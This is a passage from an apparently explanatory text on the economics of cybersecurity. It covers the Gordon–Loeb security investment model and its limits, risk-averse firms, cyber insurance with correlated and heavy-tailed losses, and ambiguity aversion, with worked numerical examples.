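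A fictional appliance maker in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) also spends less on a more vulnerable system, but for the opposite reason. A breach of either of its two databases would cost 100 million dollars. The company spends 4 million on the first, which has a vulnerability of 60%, and 3 million on the second, which has a vulnerability of 80%. The example assumes that the weakest systems are the easiest to improve, so after 3 million the second database is already so safe that another million would save only about 600,000. How much to spend therefore depends on how quickly spending reduces risk, and neither the original model nor this example includes data on that.

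### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's most quoted result is that, for both families, the best spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the first family, the ceiling is 25% when β = 1 and rises towards 1/e as β increases. In the worked example, the firm should spend the full 25%. In the second family, with v = 0.4 and the other numbers unchanged, the firm should spend about 142,000, or 35% of its expected loss.

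Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every breach function that fits their assumptions. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the result to a large class of functions.

Suppose each dollar cuts the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. Let s be the fraction of the original probability that remains at the best level of spending, z\*. The remaining expected loss is then s·vL. Since the last dollar saves one dollar, it cuts the probability by a fraction 1/(s·vL). All the earlier dollars cut it by at least that fraction, so s can be at most e^(−z\*/(s·vL)). Rearranging gives

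z\* ≤ s·ln(1/s)·vL.

The largest possible value of s·ln(1/s) is 1/e, reached when s is 1/e. The firm's optimal spending is therefore never more than vL/e.

The risk-neutral household in the earlier fire example almost reached this limit. Each 1,000 it spent on prevention halved the chance of fire, and it spent 1,470, or 36.8% of an average loss of 4,000. With logarithmic utility, the same household spent 2,480, or 62%, which exceeds the limit. The limit therefore depends on risk neutrality as well as on the shape of the breach function.

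A fixed cost is the simplest way to break the Gordon–Loeb limit, which caps security spending at 1/e, or about 36.8%, of the expected loss. Suppose the firm in the worked example must pay 50,000 to set up a security team before any other spending has an effect. It should still go ahead, and its total spending of 150,000 is 37.5% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their model is limited to additions to an existing security programme.

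Kjell Hausken gave the first published counterexamples in 2006. In one, spending does little at first, then becomes very effective, and finally brings diminishing returns. A firm should then spend either nothing or a substantial amount, because a small budget would be wasted. In the worked example, if a package costing 350,000 cut the breach probability from 40% to 2% and anything cheaper did nothing, the firm should buy the package, even though it costs 87.5% of the expected loss.

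Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objected that Hausken had dropped the assumption of diminishing returns, and looked for a counterexample that kept it. He used

S = v·(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero above it,

where b is the amount that makes the information completely safe. With k just above 2, the best spending can come close to half the expected loss. For example, if b is 400,000 in the worked example and k is 2, the first 100,000 cuts the breach probability from 40% to 22.5%, the second to 10%, the third to 2.5% and the fourth to zero. Each 100,000 removes fewer percentage points than the last but a larger share of the remaining risk, so the argument for the ceiling fails. The firm should spend 200,000.

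Gordon and Loeb assume that no amount of spending makes a firm completely safe. Willemson pointed out that if a curve of breach probability against spending does reach zero, its end can be replaced with a tail that never does, without changing the best amount to spend. If the curve's second derivative may also be discontinuous, the best amount can approach 100% of the expected loss. It cannot be higher for a risk-neutral firm, because security never saves more than the expected loss.

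The 37% figure therefore follows from the curves that Gordon and Loeb assumed. Willemson saw no reason to think that any function in their two families describes a real system, and suggested that the next task was to find functions that do. Until someone measures such functions, 37% is a reasonable warning against spending most of an expected loss on gradual improvements, but it is little help in deciding whether to replace an obsolete system.

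### Attacks in clusters, and firms that use AI

The original model has a single period and one possible attack. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets a firm adjust its spending throughout the year as attacks arrive. Each attack makes others more likely for a while, as when many criminals exploit a newly discovered weakness. In the main simulation, attacks start at a rate of 27 a year. Each one immediately adds 9 to the yearly rate, and half of this increase fades in about 17 days. The firm faces about 60 attacks a year. Without new spending, 65% of them succeed, and each successful attack costs 10,000 dollars on average. The firm's defences also become obsolete at a rate of 20% a year.

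The best policy spends more after a burst of attacks and reduces expected losses from about $395,000 a year to $142,000. If the firm starts with very little security, its net benefit is up to 15% higher than that of the best constant rate of spending. But Callegaro and colleagues also tested a firm that ignores the clustering of attacks and plans its spending for the year in advance, using the correct average number of attacks. The best policy beat this plan by only 0.04% to 0.6% when the firm started with no security. Most of the 15% must therefore come from planning when to spend during the year, and very little from reacting to attacks.

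Underestimating the number of attacks did much more harm. The best policy gained 7.6% to 11.4% over planning for 27 attacks a year. A firm that uses this model should therefore focus on estimating how often attacks will happen, and can largely ignore their timing.

Clustering matters so little partly because the firm in the model cares only about average losses. Clusters make some years much worse than others, and a risk-averse firm would pay to avoid that. The figures also depend on a breach function that Callegaro and colleagues took from earlier work, which had fitted it to synthetic data, and on their assumption that losses are no larger during a burst of attacks than at other times.

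Adopting new technology also changes a firm's vulnerability and possible losses. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending it. Wider use gives attackers more ways in. Choi also assumes that firms give more capable systems access to more data and more authority to act, so a break-in does more damage. For each unit of AI use, the firm should then spend √(λθ) − 1 on security, where θ is the AI's capability and λ is the cost of breaches in the industry, with the global average set to 1. If λθ is 1 or less, it should spend nothing. In health care, where Choi sets λ at 2, a rise in θ from 1 to 2 raises security spending per unit of use from 0.41 to 1. The firm uses slightly less AI, but its total security spending still doubles. Where breaches cost even more, the firm may cut its use of AI so far that total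 security spending falls. These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. The effect of capability on damage disappears if a firm gives each system only the access its task requires.

### A risk-averse firm

Gordon and Loeb wrote in a footnote that the more risk-averse a firm is, the more it would spend on security. In *An economic analysis of the optimal information security investment*, Huang, Hu and Behara (2008) replaced Gordon and Loeb's risk-neutral firm with one that maximises expected utility, and found that more risk aversion does not necessarily raise spending. Prudence can reduce a firm's spending on security, just as it can reduce a cautious household's spending on prevention.

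The table shows how much firms with different wealth and attitudes to risk should spend if they face the breach in the worked example and are certain to be attacked.

| Firm's wealth | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic utility | Utility −1/w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 117,000 | 130,000 |
| 1,200,000 | 100,000 | 88,000 | 0 |

Spending rises with risk aversion for the richer firm, as Gordon and Loeb expected, but falls for the poorer firm. A breach would leave the poorer firm with only 200,000, less whatever it had spent on security. Spending 100,000 would halve the probability of a breach to 20%, but it would also halve what the firm had left after one. The most risk-averse firm therefore keeps its money in case a breach happens.

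Huang (2010), in *Optimal Investment in Information Security*, summarises two other results of the 2008 analysis. A risk-averse firm spends nothing if the potential loss is below some minimum. Above that, its spending increases with the potential loss and may come close to it, but never exceeds it. A firm that spent more than 1,000,000 to avoid losing 1,000,000 would be worse off, even without a breach, than if it had spent nothing and suffered one. The limit on spending is much higher than Gordon and Loeb's, since a loss of 1,000,000 with a 40% chance has an expected value of only 400,000.

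Risk aversion also makes the firm's problem harder to state, because the firm needs separate estimates of the chance of an attack and the damage it would do. Gordon and Loeb could combine the two because a risk-neutral firm treats a certain loss of 1,000,000 like a 50% chance of losing 2,000,000, whereas a risk-averse firm considers the 50% chance worse.

### Does a firm have a utility function?

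Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about one person's ranking of lotteries. A company has shareholders, managers and lenders, who may rank the same lotteries differently. Robert Wilson showed in 1968 that a group can act as if it had a single utility function if its members agree on the probabilities and share all gains and losses efficiently by a fixed rule. A company's stakeholders rarely share its losses this way. Lenders lose nothing until the shareholders have lost everything, and an employee may lose her job.

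Shareholders who own stock in many firms have little reason to want any one of them to be cautious. Suppose an investor owns a thousandth of each of 1,000 firms, and each firm has a 20% chance each year of losing 1,000,000 in a breach. If the breaches are independent, her share of the losses averages 200,000 a year, and in most years it falls between 175,000 and 225,000. If one firm spends an extra 30,000 to reduce its risk, her total risk hardly changes, so she wants the firm to spend more on security only if that raises its average profit. Attacks that hit many firms at once would weaken this argument.

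David Mayers and Clifford Smith asked in 1982 why companies with such shareholders still buy insurance at prices above their expected losses. They and later economists found several reasons that do not depend on the shareholders' attitude to risk. One is that insurers also sell services, such as handling claims and inspecting buildings, that many firms would find expensive to provide themselves.

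A firm should also spend more on security if a breach could bankrupt it or bring it close to bankruptcy, because suppliers then demand cash, customers leave and lawyers charge fees. If these effects added 500,000 to the cost of a 1,000,000 breach, the firm in the worked example, still risk-neutral, should spend about 145,000 on security instead of 100,000.

Mayers and Smith also gave taxes as a reason for firms to insure, and Smith and René Stulz developed the argument in 1985. Suppose a firm earns 600,000 in a normal year and has a 20% chance of a breach that turns this into a loss of 400,000. If it pays 25% tax on profits and gets no refund on losses, its tax bill averages 120,000. With full insurance at the fair premium of 200,000, it earns 400,000 every year and pays 100,000 in tax. Insurance saves it an average of 20,000 a year in tax, though the saving is smaller if the firm can set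 a loss against later profits.

In 1993 Kenneth Froot, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein studied firms that find it expensive to raise money from outside. If a breach drains such a firm's cash, the firm must either pay more for new funds or give up profitable projects. The cost of the breach includes those lost profits.

A chief executive may be more cautious than shareholders because her salary and reputation depend on one company, while they can spread their investments. Mayers and Smith found in 1990 that insurance companies whose owners had less varied investments bought more reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Peter Tufano's 1996 study of gold mining firms found that managers who held more of their company's shares did more to protect the company against changes in the gold price, while those who held more share options did less. Options gain value when the share price rises,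 but managers lose nothing further on them once it has fallen far enough. A firm's apparent attitude to risk therefore depends partly on how it pays its managers.

How much the firm should spend depends on which of these reasons applies. Bankruptcy costs make a breach more expensive, and in Gordon and Loeb's model a more expensive breach always justifies more spending on prevention. With a concave utility function for the firm's wealth, the best amount may instead be lower, as it was for the poorer firm in the table. If the reasons are costs that someone can estimate, adding them to the loss is better than inventing a utility function for the firm. A concave function is more appropriate for a small business whose owner has most of her savings in it.

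Some firms set a limit on losses instead of choosing a utility function. *A value-at-risk approach to information security investment* (2008) used data on daily activity at a large American financial institution to simulate its daily losses from security problems. Managers could then choose how much to spend according to their risk preferences, instead of minimising expected cost. They still had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and Chong's examples showed that a small change in the confidence level can switch the best choice from preventing breaches to limiting the damage.

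### When someone else bears the loss

Limited liability pushes firms in the other direction. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and creditors or victims bear any further loss. If a firm with assets of 300,000 and no debts bet 600,000 on a fair coin toss, its shareholders would end up with either 900,000 or nothing, an average of 450,000. They would gain from a bet with an average payoff of zero because someone else would bear half of the possible loss.

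The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause may take too little care, and called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose this firm faces the breach in the worked example and would owe the whole 1,000,000 to its customers. Its shareholders would have nothing after a breach, whatever the firm had spent on security, so they choose z to maximise (1 − S)·(300,000 − z). They spend about 26,000, which leaves the probability of a breach at 32%. If the firm had enough assets to pay its customers in full, they would spend 100,000, and the probability would fall to 20%.

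## Insuring many firms against cyber attack

A firm that has spent the right amount on security still faces some risk of a breach, which it can insure against. Cyber insurers have two problems that fire insurers mostly avoid. One firm's poor security can expose other firms, and a single attack or software fault can hit thousands of policyholders on the same day.

### What a cyber policy covers

A cyber insurer promises to compensate the buyer, up to a limit, for losses from specified computer incidents over a fixed period. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, explain that policies may cover the buyer's own losses, such as the cost of recovering data, and claims against the buyer by customers or other firms. Most policies set rather tight limits on each kind of loss and exclude damage to reputation and falls in the share price. Many countries forbid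 insurance against regulatory fines. A breach therefore leaves a firm with some uninsurable losses. Because these occur together with the insured losses, they give the firm a reason to insure the rest more fully, as lost income did for the household after a fire.

The cyber-insurance market grew slowly. In the 1990s few firms bought cover and few made claims. Insurers took the lack of claims as a sign that risk was building up, and in the early 2000s fear of a "cyber hurricane" led reinsurers to stop covering cyber risk. Industry estimates put worldwide premiums at $2 billion in 2015 and $3.25 billion in 2016.

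From 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, caused the highest losses cyber insurers had yet seen. In *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints*, Lopez and Nkameni (2026) cite a survey by the French association of corporate risk managers. Among medium-sized French companies, insurers paid out 45% of premiums in claims in 2020, 36% in 2021 and 100% in 2022. In 2022, premiums in the survey rose by 84% and the number of insured firms by 53%. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) report in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* that insurers also pass an unusually large share of their cyber business to reinsurers, which they interpret as discomfort with the risk.

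Rainer Böhme and Galina Schwartz proposed a common framework for models of the cyber-insurance market in 2010. It has five parts: the network that connects firms, the firms that might buy cover, the insurers, what each party knows, and the outside bodies that can change the rules, such as regulators and software makers. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *Modeling Cyber-Insurance*, when they sorted the existing models this way, they found that the formal models cast doubt on whether a market could survive, even though people argued informally that insurance would improve network security.

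In the simplest model, every firm is alike. It has wealth w and faces a loss l with probability D(s), which falls as it spends more on security, s. It can buy cover x at a price of π per unit, and chooses s and x to maximise

D(s)·u(w − s − l + (1 − π)x) + (1 − D(s))·u(w − s − πx).

If insurers cannot see each firm's security and charge every firm the same fair price, based on the security they expect, each firm buys full cover and spends nothing on prevention. Böhme and colleagues note that when insurers charge more than the fair price, they can sell cover only if firms are risk-averse enough and security spending is not too good a substitute for insurance.

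Some firms are also more careful than others, and an insurer can't easily tell which. If it charges them all the same price, careless firms buy the most cover and careful ones drop out, which economists call adverse selection. Certificates of good practice only partly solve this problem. The American retailer Target was certified for payment security just before its large breach in 2013.

### When one firm's security depends on another's

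The breach at Target began with a security hole at one of its suppliers. Economists call it interdependent security when one party's risk depends on how well others protect themselves. In *Interdependent Security* (2002), Kunreuther and Heal analysed the problem using the example of airlines that transfer baggage to one another, then applied their analysis to computer networks.

Suppose two firms have linked systems. An unprotected firm has a 0.1 chance of a direct breach, and it can remove this risk for 90. An unprotected firm also has a 0.2 chance of passing a breach to its partner, which the partner cannot prevent. A breach costs 1,000, and a second one does no further damage. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

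| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 90 | 90 + 200 = 290 |
| Firm does not protect | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 |

If its partner protects, a firm should protect too, since its cost is then 90 rather than 100. If its partner does not protect, the firm should not either, since its cost is then 280 rather than 290. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone.

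Protection is worth 100 to a firm with a careful partner but only 80 to a firm with a careless one, because a fifth of the time a breach would spread from the careless partner anyway. In general, there are two equilibria when the cost of protection lies between p(1 − q)L and pL, where p is the chance of a direct breach, q the chance of contagion and L the loss.

If protection cost 150 instead of 90, neither firm would protect whatever the other did, although both would be better off paying 150 than 280. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is harder to fix than the problem at 90. At 90, each firm would protect if assured that the other would, but at 150 each would break a promise to protect. Böhme and colleagues' example is also a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm would just break even on extra security if it stood alone, so even slight dependence on the other firm makes extra security unprofitable.

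Kunreuther and Heal assumed risk-neutral firms. Both equilibria also exist for firms with logarithmic utility and wealth of 2,000, but the one in which neither firm protects itself barely holds. With an unprotected partner, a firm's certainty equivalent is 1,647.2 without protection and 1,646.8 with it. Risk aversion increases the loss from being in the bad equilibrium instead of the good one, from 190 to 263 in certainty equivalents.

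The probability of contagion, q, can exceed the probability of a direct loss, p, in a case like Target's, where attackers go through one firm to reach another. A virus must infect the first machine before it can spread, so Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is at most p in computer networks. With both probabilities at 0.1, two equilibria exist only if protection costs between 90 and 100.

Protecting a computer is worth less to its owner as the number of unprotected machines on the network grows, because a virus can infect every machine it reaches, while a bomb in a suitcase explodes only once. In a network of n computers where nobody else protects, protection is worth p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L to a single owner. With p and q both at 0.1 and L at 1,000, this is 90 with one unprotected neighbour, 39 with nine and less than 1 with 49. In the airline version it never falls below 90, because adding airlines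 also reduces the chance that a given bag reaches any one of them. If everyone else on the computer network protects, protection is worth the full 100 whatever the size of the network. Getting enough owners to protect may therefore persuade the rest.

In the two-firm example, a fine of just over 10 for failing to protect would be enough to make protection the better choice for each firm, whatever the other did. Making firms liable for the damage they pass on would work as long as protection cost no more than 300, but courts would have to establish where each breach began, which could be difficult. Investigators took months to trace the suitcase bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, and a firm's own staff can falsify digital traces.

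How strong these effects are in practice is an open question. Böhme and colleagues reviewed the field and found no measurements of interdependent security in a real network.

### Losses that strike together

Interdependence affects how much firms spend on security. Correlation, the tendency of losses to strike many firms at once, is mainly a problem for the insurer. Firms use the same operating systems, software libraries and cloud services, so one flaw can expose them all.

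Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 5% chance each year of a loss of 1. It expects to pay 50 in total. If the losses are independent, the variance of the total is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5, and the standard deviation is about 7. If all the losses strike together, the insurer pays 1,000 in one year out of twenty and nothing in the others. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 218.

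Even a small correlation between policies greatly increases the variance. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance is 47.5 × (1 + 999ρ).

| Correlation between two policies | Standard deviation of total claims | As a share of expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 22.8 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 49.2 | 98% |
| 1 | 217.9 | 436% |

Selling more policies helps much only when claims are independent, as in the first row. With 10,000 independent policies, the standard deviation falls from 14% of expected claims to 4%. With the same number of policies and a correlation of 0.01 between claims, it falls only from 46% to 44%.

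Buyers pay for the insurer's capital through the loading on their premiums. Suppose the insurer must be able to pay every claim in 99.5% of years, and each unit of capital it holds beyond the fair premiums costs 0.1 a year. If losses are independent, it needs about 19 units, which adds about 4% to the fair premium. If all losses occur together, it needs 950 units, which adds 190%. At that price, a firm with logarithmic utility would buy cover only if the loss would take more than 69% of its wealth.

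Böhme and colleagues simulated a milder case with 200 firms, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million. When a shared event, such as a newly discovered flaw in standard software, determined 30% of the loss probability, the insurer had a non-negligible risk of paying out $100 million, compared with an average payout of $40 million.

There is still little data on how correlated cyber losses are. In 2006 Böhme and Gaurav Kataria found that attacks on 35 decoy computers around the world tended to rise and fall together, but they measured attacks rather than losses.

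Cloud computing is a clear example of this shared dependence. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, cite a survey in which five companies held more than 95% of the market in 2022. In their ordinary case, cloud interruptions hit customers more or less separately, and the insurer can rely on averages. In their stressed case, a provider fails for all its users at once, and every policyholder who depends on it makes a claim.

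An insurer can reduce this risk by spreading its customers across providers, much as a property insurer avoids covering a whole coastline. Suppose the 1,000 policies in the example are divided equally among five providers that fail independently, and each failure hits all 200 customers. The standard deviation falls from 218 to 97, which is still fourteen times the figure for independent losses. A hundred providers would reduce it to 22, but an insurer cannot create more providers.

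The best mix is not an equal split, because providers differ. Lopez and Nkameni ask how much of its customers' turnover an insurer should have exposed to each provider. For a given expected payout, they minimise

½·w′Σw + λ·m′w,

where w lists the exposures to each provider, Σ holds the variances and covariances of ordinary losses, m measures the loss per unit of exposure if a provider fails completely, and λ sets how much total failures count. They applied this to a made-up portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized firms.

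In most versions the largest share went to the provider that broke down most often, which had an 81% chance of an interruption in a year. The insurer charges a percentage on top of expected claims, so customers of an unreliable provider bring in more profit in ordinary years. But they would all claim at once if that provider failed completely, a risk the λ term is meant to limit.

This criterion does not require the probability of a total failure, which Lopez and Nkameni consider impossible to estimate accurately. They suggest basing λ on the capital that the insurer is prepared to set aside. An insurer that maximised expected utility would need that probability.

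### When the average loss may be infinite

Some events are also far larger than the rest. In a study of 994 cyber incidents between 1971 and 2009, Christian Biener, Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs found a median loss of $1.9 million, a mean of $40.5 million and a maximum of $13.3 billion.

Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is x⁻ᵃ if the smallest loss is 1. A smaller exponent a gives a heavier tail, so extreme losses are more likely. When a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. The table gives the average payout per loss for a given policy limit.

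| Policy limit | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 75.2 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 11.0 | infinite |

With an exponent of 0.8, there is therefore no fair premium for unlimited cover. If an insurer estimated one from past claims, its estimate would jump whenever a new record loss arrived. Pooling also raises the amount of money needed per policy. To be as sure of paying its claims as an insurer with one policy, an insurer with 1,000 independent policies of this kind needs about 5.6 times as much money per policy.

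A risk-neutral firm facing a power-law loss with an infinite average has an expected utility of minus infinity with or without a firewall, so expected utility theory gives it no basis for deciding whether to buy one. Risk aversion makes the problem worse. With the exponential utility function that Lopez and Nkameni use in their work on index insurance, expected utility is minus infinity for every power-law loss, even one with a finite average.

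A lottery worth minus infinity violates the continuity axiom, because adding even the smallest chance of it to a lottery of finite value makes the combination worth minus infinity too. The proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem described earlier avoided this problem by allowing only a finite number of outcomes. With infinitely many, continuity holds for every possible lottery only if utility is bounded above and below.

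Real losses are bounded, because a policy has a limit, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and no event can destroy more than the world contains. These bounds make expected utility and the fair premium finite, but the premium is still hard to calculate. With a tail exponent of 0.8, raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 more than triples the fair premium, and most of the increase comes from losses that an insurer has rarely or never seen. A limit on each policy also doesn't restrict how many customers claim at once. Lopez and Nkameni rely on limits to treat individual cloud claims as moderate, and see the danger in the number of victims. Losses above the limit fall on the insured firm, or on its customers if the firm cannot pay.

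Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses have an infinite average. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and concluded that they mostly do, whatever the business sector or type of risk. Its estimates of the exponent, calculated from the largest losses, were below 1. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, concluded the opposite from complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie, one of the country's two national police forces. Biener and colleagues had found that cyber losses had a shorter tail than other operational losses such as fraud.

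Differences in data sources may explain much of the disagreement. Police complaints probably include many small losses, while databases built from public reports are likely to favour large ones. Studies also measure different things. Böhme and colleagues point out that the number of records stolen has the heaviest tails, and that the tails of monetary losses look more moderate. Cost may rise more slowly than the number of records. If cost rose with the square root of that number, a tail exponent of 0.8 for records would become 1.6 for money, which gives a finite average loss.

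*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that hacking breaches at American firms were becoming more heavy-tailed, and that either of two curves described them well. One was an extremely heavy-tailed power law cut off at a maximum size, without which its average would be infinite. The other was a lognormal curve, which has a finite average without a cut-off. When both fit, whether the average is finite depends on assumptions about breaches larger than any so far.

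The most recent estimate concerns events that hit many firms at once. Only 24 cyber events in 30 years have cost the economy more than about $800 million, too few to fit a curve. Henderson and colleagues added smaller events by using a language model to find insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause. This gave them more than 150 events and over 5,000 claims. They measured each event by its number of victims, because claims show only insured losses. The four known catastrophes of the period were all among the ten largest events on this measure.

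The test did not reject a power law. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times rarer. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest event of those years would happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. They call this "catastrophic, but not extraordinary relative to other insurance lines."

Their figures are less reassuring when used to calculate a fair premium. If events ten times as large are only about six times as rare, each tenfold increase in size contributes more to the average than the one before. The implied exponent is about 0.8, and with an exponent below 1 the average is finite only because the number of possible victims is limited. Using the number of victims as a proxy for cost adds uncertainty, as does extending a curve fitted to five years of claims to an event expected once in 200 years.

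### Does insurance make firms safer?

Kunreuther and Heal show how an insurer can solve the two-firm problem. If one insurer covers both firms, it can require both to protect and take 100 off each premium, more than the 90 each spends on protection. If each firm has its own insurer, and the insurer suspects that the other firm is unprotected, it will offer only 80 off, and neither firm will protect. The scheme therefore works best with a monopoly insurer, which can also overcharge. Böhme and colleagues add that competing insurers would have to share information about their customers' security to a degree unknown in other kinds of insurance.

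The scheme also depends on the insurer seeing what firms do. With full cover and a premium that ignores care, moral hazard removes the good equilibrium. A deductible can restore it only if it is very large. If the partner protects, protection saves the firm a tenth of the deductible on average, so the deductible must be at least 900 to justify spending 90. The policy would then cover at most 100 of a 1,000 loss. If the partner does not protect, no deductible is large enough to justify the spending.

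*Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) concludes from its model that relying on insurers to guide firms' security is unlikely to bring the expected coordination and may lower total investment in security. Nikhil Shetty and colleagues found in 2010 that insurance does not in general produce the highest level of security, even when it makes everyone as well off as possible. This result alone does not count against insurance, because a firm in the Gordon–Loeb model also does best by accepting some breaches.

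Insurers have tried to act as the optimistic models suggest. Henderson and colleagues report that after the ransomware losses of 2020 to 2022, insurers demanded better security, rejected more applicants and raised prices. Callegaro and colleagues observe that policies increasingly include prevention requirements and security services, though insurers still see only part of what a firm does. If the insurer or its partner runs the firm's defences, it avoids this problem, and the arrangement particularly suits small firms without security expertise.

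If an insurer's claims fall after it tightens its requirements, it is hard to tell whether insurance made firms safer. Its customers may have improved their security, or the insurer may have kept only those that were already careful. Total security rises only in the first case. Distinguishing the two would take data on the same firms before and after they bought cover, or on similar firms that were refused it.

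*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) judges that insurers have so far struggled to overcome the coordination problems in cyber security. It also warns that insurance against ransomware may encourage attacks, just as kidnap insurance can encourage kidnapping, because criminals expect to be paid. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that bans on kidnap insurance reduced kidnapping, but insurers in markets that allow such insurance have worked to limit the problem.

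The case that cyber insurance improves security currently rests mainly on models in which insurers can observe how much care their customers take and coordinate their efforts. Insurers have become stricter since 2020, which is necessary for insurance to improve security but weak evidence that it does.

### What is known about the buyers

All these models require an estimate of firms' risk aversion, but there is very little data to base one on. Lopez and Nkameni faced this problem when predicting how many firms would prefer index insurance to an ordinary policy. An index policy pays according to something easy to measure, such as how many days a firm's systems were down, instead of the actual loss. It pays quickly and costs less to run, but the payment may not match the damage. Lopez and Nkameni assumed that each firm maximises an exponential utility function, and had to guess how risk aversion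 varies across firms.

They inferred a minimum level of risk aversion from the fact that existing customers had accepted the market price. They based the rest of the distribution on the French survey. Total premiums had risen by 84% and the number of insured firms by 53%, so the average firm was paying about 20% more. They doubled this figure, assumed that half of all policyholders would accept a 40% increase, and chose an exponential curve to match. They call the resulting distribution their "most questionable assumption" and present the exercise as an illustration.

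The estimate of minimum risk aversion is questionable. The average premium may have risen because larger firms joined, and the figures don't show what the firms that left would have paid. The price of insurance is uncertain too. Insurers paid out about 60% of premiums on average over the three years, so Lopez and Nkameni set the loading at 40%. But if claims are 60% of the premium, the premium is 67% above the fair one. Buyers who accept a higher loading must be more risk-averse, so the estimated minimum would have to rise.

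Even a reliable price would not be enough to infer a firm's risk aversion. The survey recorded 30 claims among 492 medium-sized firms, a rate of about 6% a year, and the average loss in the synthetic claims that Lopez and Nkameni used was about €109,000. At a 67% loading, full cover would cost about €10,900. With exponential utility, a firm would prefer this to no insurance only if its absolute risk aversion were at least 0.0000095 per euro. That is a relative risk aversion of about 2 for a firm worth €200,000, which is quite ordinary, but 95 for a firm worth €10 million, which is about as implausible as the figures for home insurance deductibles.

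A larger firm that buys at this price probably has another reason to insure, such as the services that come with the policy. Böhme and colleagues note that insurers may provide professional teams to deal with an incident, and a firm without its own experts may value this help more than the payout. A model that attributed the whole purchase to a curved utility function would then mispredict how the firm responds to a higher limit, a larger deductible or a policy that pays by the day.

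## Protecting against a loss whose probability is unknown

In the examples so far, the household, firm or insurer has known the probability of a loss. In computer security, experts often disagree about that probability and have little data to settle it. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. In Savage's extension of expected utility theory, ambiguity makes no difference to a single decision. If a firm thinks the chance of a breach is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, it averages the two and acts as it would with a known chance of 6%.

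### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, ambiguity, and the Savage axioms* that many people do not treat unknown odds like known ones. He imagined two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A person names an urn and a colour, draws a ball from that urn, and wins 100 if it has that colour. Most people don't care which colour they name, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture.

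No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one must think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, she must think the chance of black in the unknown urn is below one half too, but the two chances have to add up to one.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets in the first, so under Savage's axioms anyone who prefers red in the first pair must prefer "red or yellow" in the second. As in the Allais paradox, the part that both options share affects people's choices. In Allais's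 problem the shared part changes how close an option is to certainty, and here it changes whether people know their odds.

### Planning for the worst case, and a smoother alternative

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. In their model, a person considers a set of probabilities instead of a single one. She values each option at its lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the option with the highest value. If she thinks that the unknown urn holds between 25 and 75 red balls, a bet on either colour has at worst a 25% chance of winning, so she prefers the known urn.

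Her choice depends only on the ends of the range, however improbable she finds them. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a model in 2005 that also takes account of how much credence she gives each possibility. If she gives credence q₁ to the first possible set of odds, q₂ to the second and so on, she values an option at

q₁·φ(EU₁) + q₂·φ(EU₂) + …,

where EU₁ is the option's expected utility if the first set of odds is the true one, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is Savage's theory. If φ is concave, she dislikes options whose expected utility depends on which odds are true, and economists call her ambiguity-averse. The shape of u still describes her attitude to known risks.

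For example, suppose she thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 red balls, and φ is the square root of expected winnings. She then values a bet on red as much as a bet with the same prize and a known chance of winning of (0.5 × √25 + 0.5 × √75)² ≈ 47 in 100. As φ becomes more sharply curved, her choices approach those of someone who plans for the worst case.

### A firm with two expert opinions

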